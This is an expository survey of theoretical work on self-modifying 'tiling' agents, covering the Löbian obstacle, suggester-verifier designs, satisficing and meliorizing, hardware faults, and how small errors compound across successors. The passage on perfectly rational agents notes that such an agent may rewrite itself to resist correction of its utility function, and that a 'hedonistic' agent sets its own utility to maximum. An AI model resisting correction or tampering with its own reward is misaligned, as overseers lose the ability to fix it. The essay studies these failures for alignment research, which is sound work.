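Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* restates the draft's rule for action. An agent that uses a proof system S takes an action a only if it has found a proof in S that a → G, where G means that the agent's goal is achieved. If the goal is to deliver the parcels by noon, the agent sends the truck over the pass only after proving that if it does, the parcels will arrive by noon.

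Building a successor is also an action, so it needs a proof too. Suppose the agent uses a system T and wants to build a copy of itself with the same goal and the same system. By reading the copy's program, the agent can prove that the copy will take an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves G. The agent must then infer "this action achieves G" from "T proves that this action achieves G".

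If the agent knew which action the copy would take, it could look for the proof itself. But the Vingean principle requires the agent to approve the copy without knowing this. The agent must therefore accept the step in advance for every action the copy might take, which means proving in T that T's own proofs about such actions are sound.

### Löb's theorem

The notation □φ means "T proves φ", where T is a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. So T can prove "if this is provable, it is true" only for statements it already proves.

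The proof uses three facts about T. If T proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. T proves that if X → Y and X are both provable, then so is Y. And T proves that whatever is provable is provably provable. The argument also needs a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves supplies one. The steps are then:

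1. T proves L → (□L → φ), because of how L is built.
2. T therefore proves □L → □(□L → φ), and from this □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. T also proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □φ.
4. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Combining this with step 3, T proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
6. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

The first three steps hold for any φ, but step 4 assumes that T proves □φ → φ. If T proved this for every φ, it would prove every sentence, including "0 = 1".

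For the agent with the truck, let φ be the statement that if the copy drives the truck into the sea, the parcels will arrive by noon. To approve the copy, the agent would have to prove in T that if T proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove φ, and the agent would be permitted to drive into the sea. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*. It arises even if all the copy's proofs are sound. People who use arithmetic generally believe that it proves only truths, but arithmetic cannot prove this.

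### Weaker and weaker successors

An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system. Let T+1 be T together with the assumption that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T+1 can approve a successor that uses T, because it can conclude that whatever the successor proves is true. Likewise, an agent that uses T+2 can approve a successor that uses T+1. But each handoff uses up one level. If the first agent uses T+10, its tenth successor uses only T and can't approve a copy of itself.

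Starting at an infinite level doesn't help. An agent that assumes the soundness of T+n for every finite n would still have to give its successor one particular finite level, and the levels would then run out as before. Higher infinite levels fail too, because any descending sequence of levels ends after finitely many steps.

Weaker systems also prove less. In one example from logic, a player cuts heads off a hydra, a branching monster that grows new heads in reply. Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) can prove that the player wins against a hydra of any particular height, but it can't prove that the player wins at every height. Adding the assumption that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true makes the general statement provable. An agent that hands over to a weaker successor therefore gives up conclusions that it could reach itself.

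The draft has two technical ways around the obstacle. The first uses an endless series of systems in which each Tₙ has the axiom that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, provided that n doesn't encode a contradiction in set theory. Anyone can check this condition for a particular n, but T can't prove it for all n, which stops the systems from proving their own consistency. No agent in the chain uses a system weaker than T, but the first system proves that set theory is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes. The second method, *parametric polymorphism*, adds an unknown whole number κ to the language. As long as κ is above zero, the agent accepts that whatever its system proves is true when κ is replaced by κ − 1. One can show from outside the system that κ may be as large as one likes, so trust never has to run out, but it is unclear what κ would mean to an agent that reasoned with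 it. In the abstract MIRI printed, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that their methods only partially address "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence".

### New information and the suggester

The draft then gives the successor sensors, whose readings the parent can't know when it builds the successor. This complicates the logic considerably, but it helps that proof is *monotonic*, meaning that a statement that follows from some axioms still follows after the agent adds more. So if the parent can prove that the successor will record only true readings, it needn't worry that a reading will overturn a proof it was relying on.

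Monotonicity also allows the agent to be split into two parts. A *suggester* looks for actions and proofs by any method, and a simple *verifier* checks each proof and carries out the action if the proof is valid. The suggester doesn't have to be trustworthy, because withholding a fact can't make a valid proof invalid. The worst an incompetent or even hostile suggester can do is withhold the proof of a good action, in which case the agent does nothing.

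Expected utilities aren't monotonic. In the draft's example, an agent takes any action with an expected value of more than $20, and one action pays $50 if a fair coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails. The expected value of this action is 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $10 = $30 (the draft incorrectly gives $25, which is also above $20), so the agent will take it. But once the agent learns that the coin has landed tails, the expected value is $10 and the agent will no longer take the action.

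Now suppose the suggester has seen the coin and the verifier hasn't. The suggester proposes the action only when the coin has landed tails. Each time, the verifier calculates an expected payoff of $30, which is correct given its own information, and approves the action, but the agent gets only $10.

Suppose the agent gets a sure $20 whenever it doesn't act. Always acting would be worth $30 on average, and acting only on heads would be worth 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $20 = $35. With this suggester, the agent averages 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $20 = $15, so it would do better to ignore the suggester and keep the $20.

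The verifier does not take into account that the suggester's making a proposal is itself evidence. An agent that knew the suggester's habits would conclude that the coin had landed tails and would refuse. But it would then have to model the suggester, which the division was meant to make unnecessary. Any part of the agent that filters options using information the verifier lacks can have the same effect by accident.

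A parent that wants to rely on a successor's expected utilities faces a similar problem. Suppose the parent has seen the coin land tails and builds a successor that doesn't know this. The parent can prove that the successor will act only if it calculates an expected utility of more than $20. The successor will calculate $30 and act, though the parent expects only $10. If the successor had relied on a sound proof instead, the parent's extra knowledge wouldn't have caused a problem, because what the successor had proved would still have been true. With expected utilities, the parent has to consider what the successor knows as well as how it reasons, much as a person who will forget a spaghetti dinner can't rely on their later credence about it.

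### The stopgap

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff get a limited result by dividing the world into two parts. One part is close to deterministic and contains the computer that runs the agents. The parent can still use proofs about this part, for instance to show which program the successor will execute. The rest of the world may be probabilistic, but the successor must observe every relevant variable in it before acting.

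In the coin example, the verifier would now have to see the coin as well, so the suggester would have no information that the verifier lacks. After tails, the verifier calculates that the action is worth $10 and refuses. After heads, it calculates $50 and accepts. For each result, the parent can prove that the successor will act only if the action is worth more than $20 given that result. The proof doesn't depend on how likely each result is.

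The draft calls this construction a hack. It makes the successor's choices safe by removing the uncertainty that expected utility was supposed to handle. A successor could not use it to choose a road before knowing the weather, and most decisions involve similar uncertainty.

The formalism can't even give a variable a probability before it is observed. It states probabilities as plain equations, so an agent that gave a variable the value 0.7 before observing it and 1 afterward could derive 0.7 = 1. The draft avoids this contradiction by leaving the variable without a value until the observation arrives. Ordinary probability theory instead distinguishes the probability before the observation from the probability conditional on it. The draft also assumes that the computer makes no errors that matter.

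### Reflection for a successor

What a probabilistic agent needs is a counterpart to the step from "the successor has proved φ" to "φ". The draft tentatively proposes one, which it numbers 7.22. Let P be the agent's probabilities and P′ the successor's. For every statement φ and number p,

P(φ and P′(φ) = p) = p × P(P′(φ) = p).

That is, the probability that φ is true and that the successor gives it probability p equals p times the probability that the successor gives it probability p.

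The weather report that is right 80% of the time satisfies this condition. There is a 0.5 chance that the successor's credence in a storm will be 0.8, and a 0.4 chance that it will be 0.8 and a storm will come. Since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the two sides are equal. If the report is right only 60% of the time but the successor treats it as 80% reliable, the left side is 0.3 while the right side is still 0.4.

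The schema is van Fraassen's Reflection in another form. If the successor has some chance of giving φ probability p, both sides can be divided by that chance, which leaves

P(φ | P′(φ) = p) = p.

This is the earlier equation with a successor's credences in place of the agent's own future credences. Summing the schema over all values of p the successor might report gives the averaged form.

Writing the condition as a product avoids dividing by zero but doesn't make the condition stronger. If the successor has probability zero of reporting exactly p, both sides are zero and the equation holds whatever the agent thinks. When a successor's credence could fall anywhere in a continuous range, every exact value may have probability zero, so a useful condition has to refer to intervals.

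At p = 1, the schema requires the agent to be certain that its successor is right about everything the successor is certain of. This is close to the soundness assumption that Löb's theorem rules out for proofs. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though he didn't show that such agents tile. Statements about the successor's own probabilities can still produce paradoxes if the schema has to hold exactly. The draft has no working agent that uses the schema, so it is a proposal about what trust should look like.

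Schema 7.22 correctly classifies the successor as untrustworthy when the parent has seen the coin and the successor hasn't. The left side is the parent's probability that the coin landed heads and the successor gives heads 0.5, which is zero because the parent knows the coin landed tails. The right side is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The schema is less help against the suggester. Before the coin lands, the parent and the verifier both give heads probability 0.5, so both sides of the equation for heads are 0.5 and the schema holds. Yet the parent expects to lose by relying on the verifier, because it knows the verifier will be asked to approve the action only after tails. Given that the agent acts, the parent's expectation has to match the verifier's estimate, but here the expectation is $10 and the estimate is $30. Dorst and colleagues' power of attorney has no such gap, because the expert chooses by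 its own estimates and nobody with further information picks which choices it gets to make.

### Maximizing, satisficing and meliorizing

The agent in the coin example accepts anything above a fixed threshold. Section 8 of the draft discusses what rule, if any, an agent with limited computing power should use instead, and describes problems with three candidates.

A *satisficer* accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level. This makes it easy for an agent to approve a successor, since it only has to show that the successor will also reach the level. But the rule permits absurd choices. Suppose an agent requires an expected utility of 2 × 10¹⁵ and finds an action that is certain to yield 10¹⁶. It could then set up a lottery with a 30% chance of taking that action, a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of destroying 10¹⁶ units of utility. The lottery's expected utility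 is 0.3 × 10¹⁶ − 0.1 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁵, exactly the required level. The agent could also approve a successor that held such lotteries. Raising the level helps only if the agent knows in advance how much it can achieve, and if it sets the level too high, it will never act.

A *maximizer* takes the best action available. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff think a bounded agent can't do this except in trivial cases, because it can't examine every option. Forty parcels can be delivered in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders, and an agent that may rewrite itself would also have to consider every program it could write.

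This objection applies to an agent that must find the best option, or prove that it has found it. Poker players don't know which play will turn out best, so they maximize expected winnings given what they know. A bounded agent could similarly choose by its best estimates and weigh the benefit of more thinking against the time it takes. But it would need sensible probabilities for the results of calculations it hasn't done, and in 2013 no one knew how to assign them.

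Even with these estimates, a maximizer might not want its successor to be a maximizer. The following year Yudkowsky studied maximizers that make a series of choices and replace themselves with a successor at every step. In the abstract, which MIRI published in June 2014, he reports that one candidate condition for tiling failed because of the optimizer's curse, and that maximizing at each stage turned out not to be optimal.

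Adding a third road to the earlier example shows how this could happen. The first two roads are each worth 50, but three times out of four at least one of them looks like it is worth 60. The third is known to be worth 52. A successor that maximizes its raw estimates takes one of the first two roads whenever either looks like 60, so the handoff is worth 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 52 = 50.5. The parent would prefer a successor that distrusts high estimates and takes the road worth 52. Yudkowsky avoided the problem with what he called an "extremely artificial function η", which should allow maximizers to tile. He was still looking for the exact conditions under which they do.

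In the draft, *meliorizing* means keeping a current plan and replacing it only with a better one. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement, works this way. A meliorizer needn't survey all its options, and it won't exchange a good plan for a lottery that is worse. But the result depends on the order in which it finds alternatives. In the draft's example, an agent must save humanity from an asteroid and starts with a plan to do nothing. The first alternative it finds is to save 1,000 people immediately and then shut down. This is better than doing nothing, so the agent does it and loses the chance to save billions.

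The agent could avoid this by comparing the alternative with continuing to search, but it would then have to estimate what it would find later and how it would act on it. The rule doesn't explain how to do this. In the post about the draft, Yudkowsky rejects all three rules for bounded agents. He calls maximizing impossible, satisficing too weak and Schmidhuber's criterion "underspecified".

Meliorizers can at least approve successors like themselves, given strong enough assumptions. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, proves this for agents with a suggester, a verifier and a fallback policy, which is what the agent does if it finds nothing better. After observing o, such an agent takes an action a only if it has a proof that

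E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := fallback)].

Here U is utility, O is the agent's observation, and A is its action. The word "do" means that the agent sets the action itself rather than only learning about it.

To approve a successor, the agent has to prove four things in its system T:

- The successor will follow its own fallback unless it has a proof, in its system T′, that another action is at least as good.
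- The successor's fallback is worth at least as much as the agent's.
- T′ is sound for the statements in question.
- The attempt to build the successor will certainly succeed.

Whatever the successor observes, it takes either its fallback or an action it has proved to be at least as good. Because T′ is sound, that proof is correct, so the successor does at least as well as its fallback after every observation, and therefore on average. Its fallback is at least as good as the agent's, so building the successor passes the test. For example, suppose both agents have the coast road, worth 60, as their fallback, and the successor will know the weather. The agent only needs to prove that the handoff is worth at least 60, even though the successor will achieve 70.

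This proof doesn't require the successor to observe every relevant variable, as the draft did. The successor's policy, including its suggester, depends only on its observation O′, and each of its comparisons is conditional on O′. The suggester therefore can't depend on a coin that the verifier's calculation leaves out. Conditioning on observations also removes the conflict between a probability of 0.7 before observing and 1 afterwards.

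Löb's theorem applies again because T must prove T′ sound. A consistent T can't prove its own soundness, so T′ can't be T itself. Without one of the draft's technical devices, each generation again gets a weaker system than the last.

Soares relaxes the requirement that building the successor be certain to work. The agent must then prove that the handoff, averaged over success and failure, beats its own fallback, while valuing a successful build at only the successor's fallback. Suppose the attempt fails one time in ten and leaves the truck in the garage, worth nothing. The handoff is then valued at 0.9 × 60 = 54, which is less than 60, so this proof doesn't justify it. But a successor that knows the weather would be worth 70, which would make the handoff worth 0.9 × 70 = 63. An agent that can prove only that its successor will do no worse than the fallback has no margin to offset the chance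 of failure.

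## Hardware errors, unknown physics and how small errors add up, 2013–2020

A hardware error, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, can make a successor report a proof it never found. When the proof-based work appeared in 2013, one reader objected that any chance of error in the theorem prover, however small, seemed to undermine both the Löbian obstacle and the ways around it. A researcher replied that a real reasoner would have to use probabilities, but that nobody yet understood how to assign them to mathematical statements, so it made sense to start with deductive logic, where logicians did understand self-reference. The difficulties might disappear once probabilities were introduced, but the researcher saw no strong reason to expect that.

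### Whether noise removes the Löbian obstacle

Suppose each handoff has a probability of 10⁻⁹ of going wrong through a hardware fault. An agent that demands proof of success will then never build a successor, because no proof can rule out the fault. It has to settle for a high probability of success, which it can split into two parts:

P(success) = P(no fault) × P(success | no fault) + P(fault) × P(success | fault).

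P(no fault) is almost 1, but P(success | no fault) concerns a successor that works exactly as designed and acts on a valid proof in T. To show that this second probability is high, the agent has to infer "this action achieves G" from "T proves that this action achieves G". Löb's theorem blocks this inference if the agent must make it by proof. Accounting for hardware faults adds a billionth to the risk and does not remove this obstacle.

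However, a probabilistic agent doesn't have to prove this step. Löb's theorem limits what T can prove, and a credence of 0.999999 in T's soundness isn't a proof. The agent might hold such a credence because relying on T has never led anyone to a false conclusion, which is roughly why people trust arithmetic. So probability may let the agent avoid this limit, but that doesn't depend on hardware faults, since an agent with perfect hardware could have the same credence.

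Muehlhauser (2013), in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, asked Fallenstein whether the obstacle would matter for a realistic AI. Fallenstein doubted that it would go away by itself. Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference that includes the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") and Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Similar arguments cause trouble for simple ways of reasoning with probabilities.

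Noise changes which reports an agent should believe. Suppose the successor reports a proof that driving the truck into the sea will deliver the parcels. Before the report, the agent gave a probability of 10⁻¹² to a valid proof existing and 10⁻¹⁰ to a fault producing this particular report. After the report, the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of a fault. As in Briggs's example of the drug LSQ, a low overall fault rate doesn't make a surprising conclusion trustworthy.

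### Proofs for an ideal computer

Fallenstein proposed that the agent first prove that a program behaves correctly on an ideal computer, or on one with known limits on its error rate. The agent would then use probabilistic reasoning and error correction to make the same behavior extremely likely on a real machine. The 2013 draft had assumed a nearly deterministic computer, which error correction can approximate. If three computers do the same calculation, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the majority is wrong about 3 times in a million. With five computers, the majority is wrong about once in 100 million.

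The agent needs error rates this low because it may make billions of rewrites. Fallenstein said that a risk below 1 in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance that the agent still has its original goals at the end. Over a billion rewrites, the total risk would be at most 10⁹ × 10⁻¹¹ = 1%. This holds even if the faults aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. If faults are independent and occur at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per rewrite, the chance of at least one is about 0.1% over a million rewrites, but about 63% over a billion.

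Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested that the agent could use *martingales* to bound the risk over a long period without making every step so safe. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Suppose the agent's estimate of its chance of eventual failure is a martingale and starts at 1%. By a standard theorem, the chance that the estimate ever reaches 50% is at most 0.01/0.50 = 2%, however many steps follow.

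This is possible because the failures can be correlated. In an extreme case, the agent's method for checking rewrites has a 1% chance of being flawed, and a flawed method will fail at the first rewrite. The total risk then stays at 1%, because once the first rewrite has succeeded, the agent knows that the method works. If every rewrite instead carried a separate 1% risk, the agent would almost certainly fail within a thousand rewrites.

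Fallenstein accepted that this would let an agent take somewhat larger risks in some circumstances. But the agent would still need extreme confidence in most of its rewrites. It couldn't get this from experiments, because it couldn't simulate in advance whether an early rewrite would still have the intended results after it had become superintelligent and spread beyond the solar system. Fallenstein thought formally verified proof was the only known way to reach such confidence.

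Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scales badly in computing time and human labor. Fallenstein expected future AIs to be better at it, partly because their designers could give them intuitions about code that translate easily into proofs. For tasks such as image processing, where it can recover from a mistake, an AI might still use methods that tend to work, but not in the code that checks whether its rewrites keep its goals.

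Critics also pointed out that an agent chooses its own rewrites, so it can stick to ones that are easy to verify. This helps less with the millionth successor, which will use design principles the first agent doesn't understand, than with the next one, whose program the agent can inspect. The first agent can approve the whole chain only by reasoning that each successor will judge the next one correctly, which brings back the Löbian obstacle.

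### Independent and shared faults

A proof about an ideal computer can't show that the agent's model of the real world is correct. If the model contains a wrong physical law, every successor may inherit it, whereas a flipped bit in one successor doesn't make the next more likely to fail.

Suppose an error changes the value of each handoff by one point. If each error is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the errors mostly cancel, and over a million handoffs the total is typically about 1,000 points, the square root of a million. If every successor makes the same error of −1, the loss is a million points. A majority vote among computers doesn't correct a shared error, because they all use the same wrong law and agree on the wrong answer.

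A small chance that the agent's model is wrong can add more risk than all the hardware faults. Suppose the agent calculates a 0.1% risk of failure over a million handoffs, assuming its model is right. It also thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 50%. Its total risk is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.6%. Making the hardware a thousand times more reliable would only reduce this to about 0.5%.

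Soares and Fallenstein give an example of what a model can leave out. In an experiment that Bird and Layzell described in 2002, a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by varying and selecting them) was assigned to make an oscillator, but it used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It wouldn't have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant. A proof about the simulated circuit could have been valid without applying to the real one.

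### Errors in the estimates

A successor can misjudge its options even if its hardware is perfect. If the present agent knows how large these errors can be, it can work out how far the successor's choice might fall short of the best option. By the earlier argument about joint estimates, if the agent's expectation for each option, given the full list of estimates, is within ε of the successor's estimate, the shortfall is at most 2ε.

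No smaller bound holds in general. For example, with ε = 3, the agent might expect 58 points from the pass and 63 from the coast, while the successor rates them at 61 and 60. The successor then takes the pass and loses 5 points. The loss could be almost 6 if the successor's two ratings were closer together.

In the truck example, leaving the choice to a perfectly informed successor was worth 70, while committing to the coast road was worth 60. If the successor's estimates still reveal the weather but may be off by up to ε, leaving the choice to it is worth at least 70 − 2ε, which beats committing tonight whenever ε is below 5.

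Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak prove the same bound for policies in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020). A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history of past actions and observations. If an agent's estimate of the value of every policy is within ε of the true value after every history, the policy it chooses is at most 2ε worse than the best.

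Because of the optimizer's curse, it isn't enough for each estimate to be right on average. In the earlier example of two roads worth 50, no estimate was off by more than 10, so the 2ε bound still holds with ε = 10. But many kinds of error have no such limit. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error among ten options averages about 1.5. Among 1,000 options it averages 3.2, and among a million 4.9. An agent that measured its successor's typical error and used it as ε would underestimate the error in the option the successor chooses, especially if the successor considers many options.

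The same thing happens to the separate estimates that make up a plan. Tětek and colleagues prove that if a plan's value rises with each of several random quantities, those quantities tend to be higher in the winning plan than in an arbitrary one. For example, a route might look best because the successor has overestimated both traffic speed and the chance of good weather.

Even errors that are zero on average can therefore cause a steady loss. In an example from Tětek and colleagues, one action yields a utility of 1 at each step and another yields 1 − 2ε. The agent's estimate of each utility is independently ε too high or too low, except that it never exceeds 1. A quarter of the time the two actions look equally good, and the agent may take the worse one. If it always breaks these ties the wrong way, it loses ε/2 per step on average. Other errors can't make up for this loss, because at best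 the agent still takes the better action.

### Many handoffs and unlimited stakes

Suppose each successor in a chain makes a choice that is at most 2ε worse than the best one available to it. Over n handoffs, the total loss can reach 2εn. With ε = 0.01 and a million handoffs, it could be 20,000 points.

The agent can limit the total loss by accepting a smaller error at each handoff. If the tolerance starts at ε and halves each time, the total loss is at most 2ε(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 4ε, however long the chain. But after thirty handoffs the tolerance is less than a billionth of its original size, and hardware with a constant fault rate eventually can't meet it.

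Another way to keep the total finite is to give later utility less weight. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, is the present value of one unit of utility at the next step. With γ = 0.9, a loss of one unit counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later. An endless chain of losses of 2ε then adds up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε.

These bounds also require a limit on the stakes. A fault with probability 10⁻⁹ reduces expected utility by at most a millionth of a point if no more than 1,000 points are at stake, but by as much as a million points if 10¹⁵ are at stake. More generally, a fault with probability p can reduce expected utility by more than ε whenever the stakes exceed ε/p. If utilities have no upper limit, some possible decision will have stakes that high, however small p is.

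A maximizer may also seek out such decisions. If its successor's credence in winning a prize of 10¹⁵ points is too high by 10⁻⁹, the successor will overvalue the gamble by a million points and prefer it to a guaranteed 900,000 points. More reliable hardware only raises the prize needed to cause the same problem.

Discounting solves this only if the stakes don't grow too fast. If utility can grow by a factor of μ at each step, its discounted total is guaranteed to be finite only when γμ is below 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, stakes can grow by 10% per step (0.9 × 1.10 = 0.99) but not by 12% (0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008). Tětek and colleagues rule out faster growth and rescale utility so that each step yields between 0 and 1. The maximum discounted total is then 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

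### Self-modification by perfectly rational agents

Tětek and colleagues took this setup from *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), which studies an agent that reasons without error and can rewrite itself freely. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and its policy for the next step. In another version of the model, it chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy.

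Such an agent's behavior depends on how it evaluates the future. A *hedonistic* agent judges future events by the utility function it will have at the time, so it gives itself a function that assigns maximum utility to everything. In one example, a chess-playing program finds a bug that lets it change its utility function this way. Once it does, it has no reason to win at chess.

An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current utility function but predicts its actions as if its policy could never change. It sees no difference between good and bad modifications, so it may damage itself by accident.

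A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but accounts for how each modification would change its later actions. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will act equally well by the original utility function. If a new policy would act worse than the initial one after some observation, adopting it would have a lower expected utility than keeping the initial one, because the agent gives every possible observation a positive probability. An optimal agent would therefore not adopt it. Repeating this argument for each modification extends the result to all later policies.

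Bill Hibbard had reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases expected value. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition. Their agent may choose arbitrarily between equally good policies, and its modifications are still harmless.

The theorem covers only situations that the agent can reach, and it assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about the world depend on the modifications. A larger limitation is that it assumes the agent can predict how every policy would act in each situation and calculate the policy's expected utility exactly. The agent therefore never has to approve a successor it can't predict, so the theorem doesn't meet the Vingean principle.

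The agent may also remove features its designers want. A learning program may need to find out more about the world by trying actions that look inferior. If these trials lower its expected utility, a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop making them. It will also resist attempts to correct its utility function.

### How a small allowance can grow

This result requires perfect rationality. Tětek and colleagues call an agent an *ε-optimizer* if its expected discounted utility is at most ε below the best achievable. They show that an agent that starts as an ε-optimizer can turn into one that performs far worse.

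Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent accepts a loss of up to 0.1. A loss of δ that arises twenty steps later counts as only 0.9²⁰ × δ today, or about 0.12δ. The agent can therefore accept a later loss of up to 0.1/0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.82. In general, the expected loss at step t can be as large as

ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

Tětek and colleagues show that the worst case comes within a factor of γ of this bound. They use a chain of policies, each of which selects the next. With the numbers above, suppose the first 44 policies take an action worth 1 and all later ones take an action worth 0. Measured from the start, the loss after step 44 is only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10 ≈ 0.097, which is within the allowed 0.1. At step 45, however, the agent gets nothing out of a possible 10. An agent that couldn't modify itself, and whose policy was within 0.1 of the best in every situation, would still be within 0.1 at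 step 45.

Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. With γ = 0.99, an allowance of 0.1 permits a loss of only 0.12 after twenty steps. With γ = 0.5, the same allowance permits the maximum loss after five steps.

The agent can also use up its allowance on a rare event. Suppose one of two observations has a probability of 0.01, and the agent builds a successor that takes a worthless action forever after seeing it. With γ = 0.9, this would cost 9 points if it happened, but only 0.09 on average, so an allowance of 0.1 covers it. (Tětek and colleagues give this example with the two observations swapped, which would make the average loss much too large.)

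Without discounting, an agent that accepts a total loss of 0.1 over a fixed number of steps can't cause a later expected loss of more than 0.1. But if each of a million successors may lose another 0.1, the total can still reach 100,000. Discounting keeps the total of these separate losses finite, but it can turn a small loss accepted by one agent into a large loss for its successors.

The first agent never loses more than 0.1 in total by its own standard, and if it truly cares less about later utility, it has no reason to object. Tětek and colleagues are more concerned about cases in which designers discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. The designers may then care as much about step 45 as about step 1, and a system that met its target at the start could fail them completely.

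By contrast, Tětek and colleagues' bound on the loss doesn't increase with time when an agent optimizes perfectly but has slightly wrong utilities, beliefs or discount factors. Everitt and colleagues' theorem implies that such an agent won't modify itself in ways that look harmful according to its own utilities and beliefs, so its successors act on the same mistaken knowledge.

| Imperfection | Largest possible loss | Example with γ = 0.9 (maximum 10) |
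|---|---|---|
| Initial policy up to ε short of the best | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.1: 0.1 at first, 0.82 after 20 steps, 10 after 44 |
| Utility of each step wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 0.2 at any time |
| Probabilities of the next observation wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.01: 1.65 at any time |

A wrong physical law belongs in the last row if it changes the agent's predictions by no more than ε at each step. These errors accumulate as the agent looks further ahead. With an error of 1% per step, its probabilities for the next 100 observations taken together could be wrong by as much as 63%. The loss in the last row is therefore larger than the one above it, although both start from an error of 0.01.

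A loss that doesn't grow can still be very large. Suppose the right discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It can have either a utility of 1 per step for seven steps and nothing afterward, or nothing for seven steps and 1 per step forever afterward. It chooses the first option, which it values at 5.2, over the second, which it values at 4.8. With the right discount factor, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2. The agent therefore loses more than 86 units of discounted utility, even though its beliefs and its utilities for single steps are correct.

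More patience also makes errors in belief more serious. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the bound for a belief error of 0.01 rises from 1.65 out of 10 to 99.5 out of 100. The true worst case could be about half this, which is still a large part of what the agent could achieve. An agent that discounts less is therefore better protected against gradual decline through self-modification, but it depends more on an accurate model of the world.

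These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will do so badly. They set a strict limit on the size of each error, whereas a real agent might make mostly small errors and a few large ones. They also leave out any way for people to correct the agent.

They don't assume that their agent knows its own ε, and they ask whether an agent that did know it would be more reluctant to modify itself. Knowing ε might not help, because the agent's reasoning about its own errors would also contain errors. To prevent the decline, the agent would have to require each successor to stay within ε of the best at the time it acts, without discounting the shortfall. It would also need some reason to expect all its later successors to meet this requirement.

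The shrinking error in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is an allowance of this kind. It enters the proof only once, so it adds to the final error without being multiplied. However, the same limit must hold for every self-modification the agent considers.

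## Probabilities that describe themselves, 2013–2015

An agent that wants to keep its errors within a tolerance needs credences about its own credences and its successor's. These higher-order credences can't always be exact. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Yudkowsky gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%."

An agent that always knows its credences exactly cannot have a consistent credence in the sentence G, "The agent's credence in G is below 0.3." If its credence in G is below 0.3, it is certain that G is true, so its credence should be 1. If its credence is 0.3 or higher, it is certain that G is false, so its credence should be 0.

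G resembles the liar paradox, which Alfred Tarski used in 1936 to show that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. Logicians usually respond by building a hierarchy of languages, each of which defines truth for the one below, or by treating some sentences as neither true nor false. In the excerpt printed in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz object to the second response because nobody working inside such a language can test whether a sentence is undefined, and because many harmless sentences about the language become undefined too. They gave every sentence a probability instead.

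### Knowing a credence to within any margin

The agent's credences first have to be *coherent*. This means that we can give a weight to each situation in which the agent's axioms hold, with the weights summing to 1, so that the agent's credence P(φ) is the total weight of the situations in which φ is true. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains that a coherent agent gives every contradiction a credence of 0 and every tautology a credence of 1. But the agent could still be certain of φ and certain that it isn't certain of φ, because its language has a symbol for its own credences, and coherence alone doesn't make that symbol match the credences it actually has.

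Christiano and his coauthors tie them together with the following principle. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(‘φ’) < b) = 1.

The quotation marks show where the agent is using its own symbol. If its credence in a storm is 0.7, the agent is certain that this credence is between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999999 and 0.7000001, but it needn't be certain that the credence is exactly 0.7.

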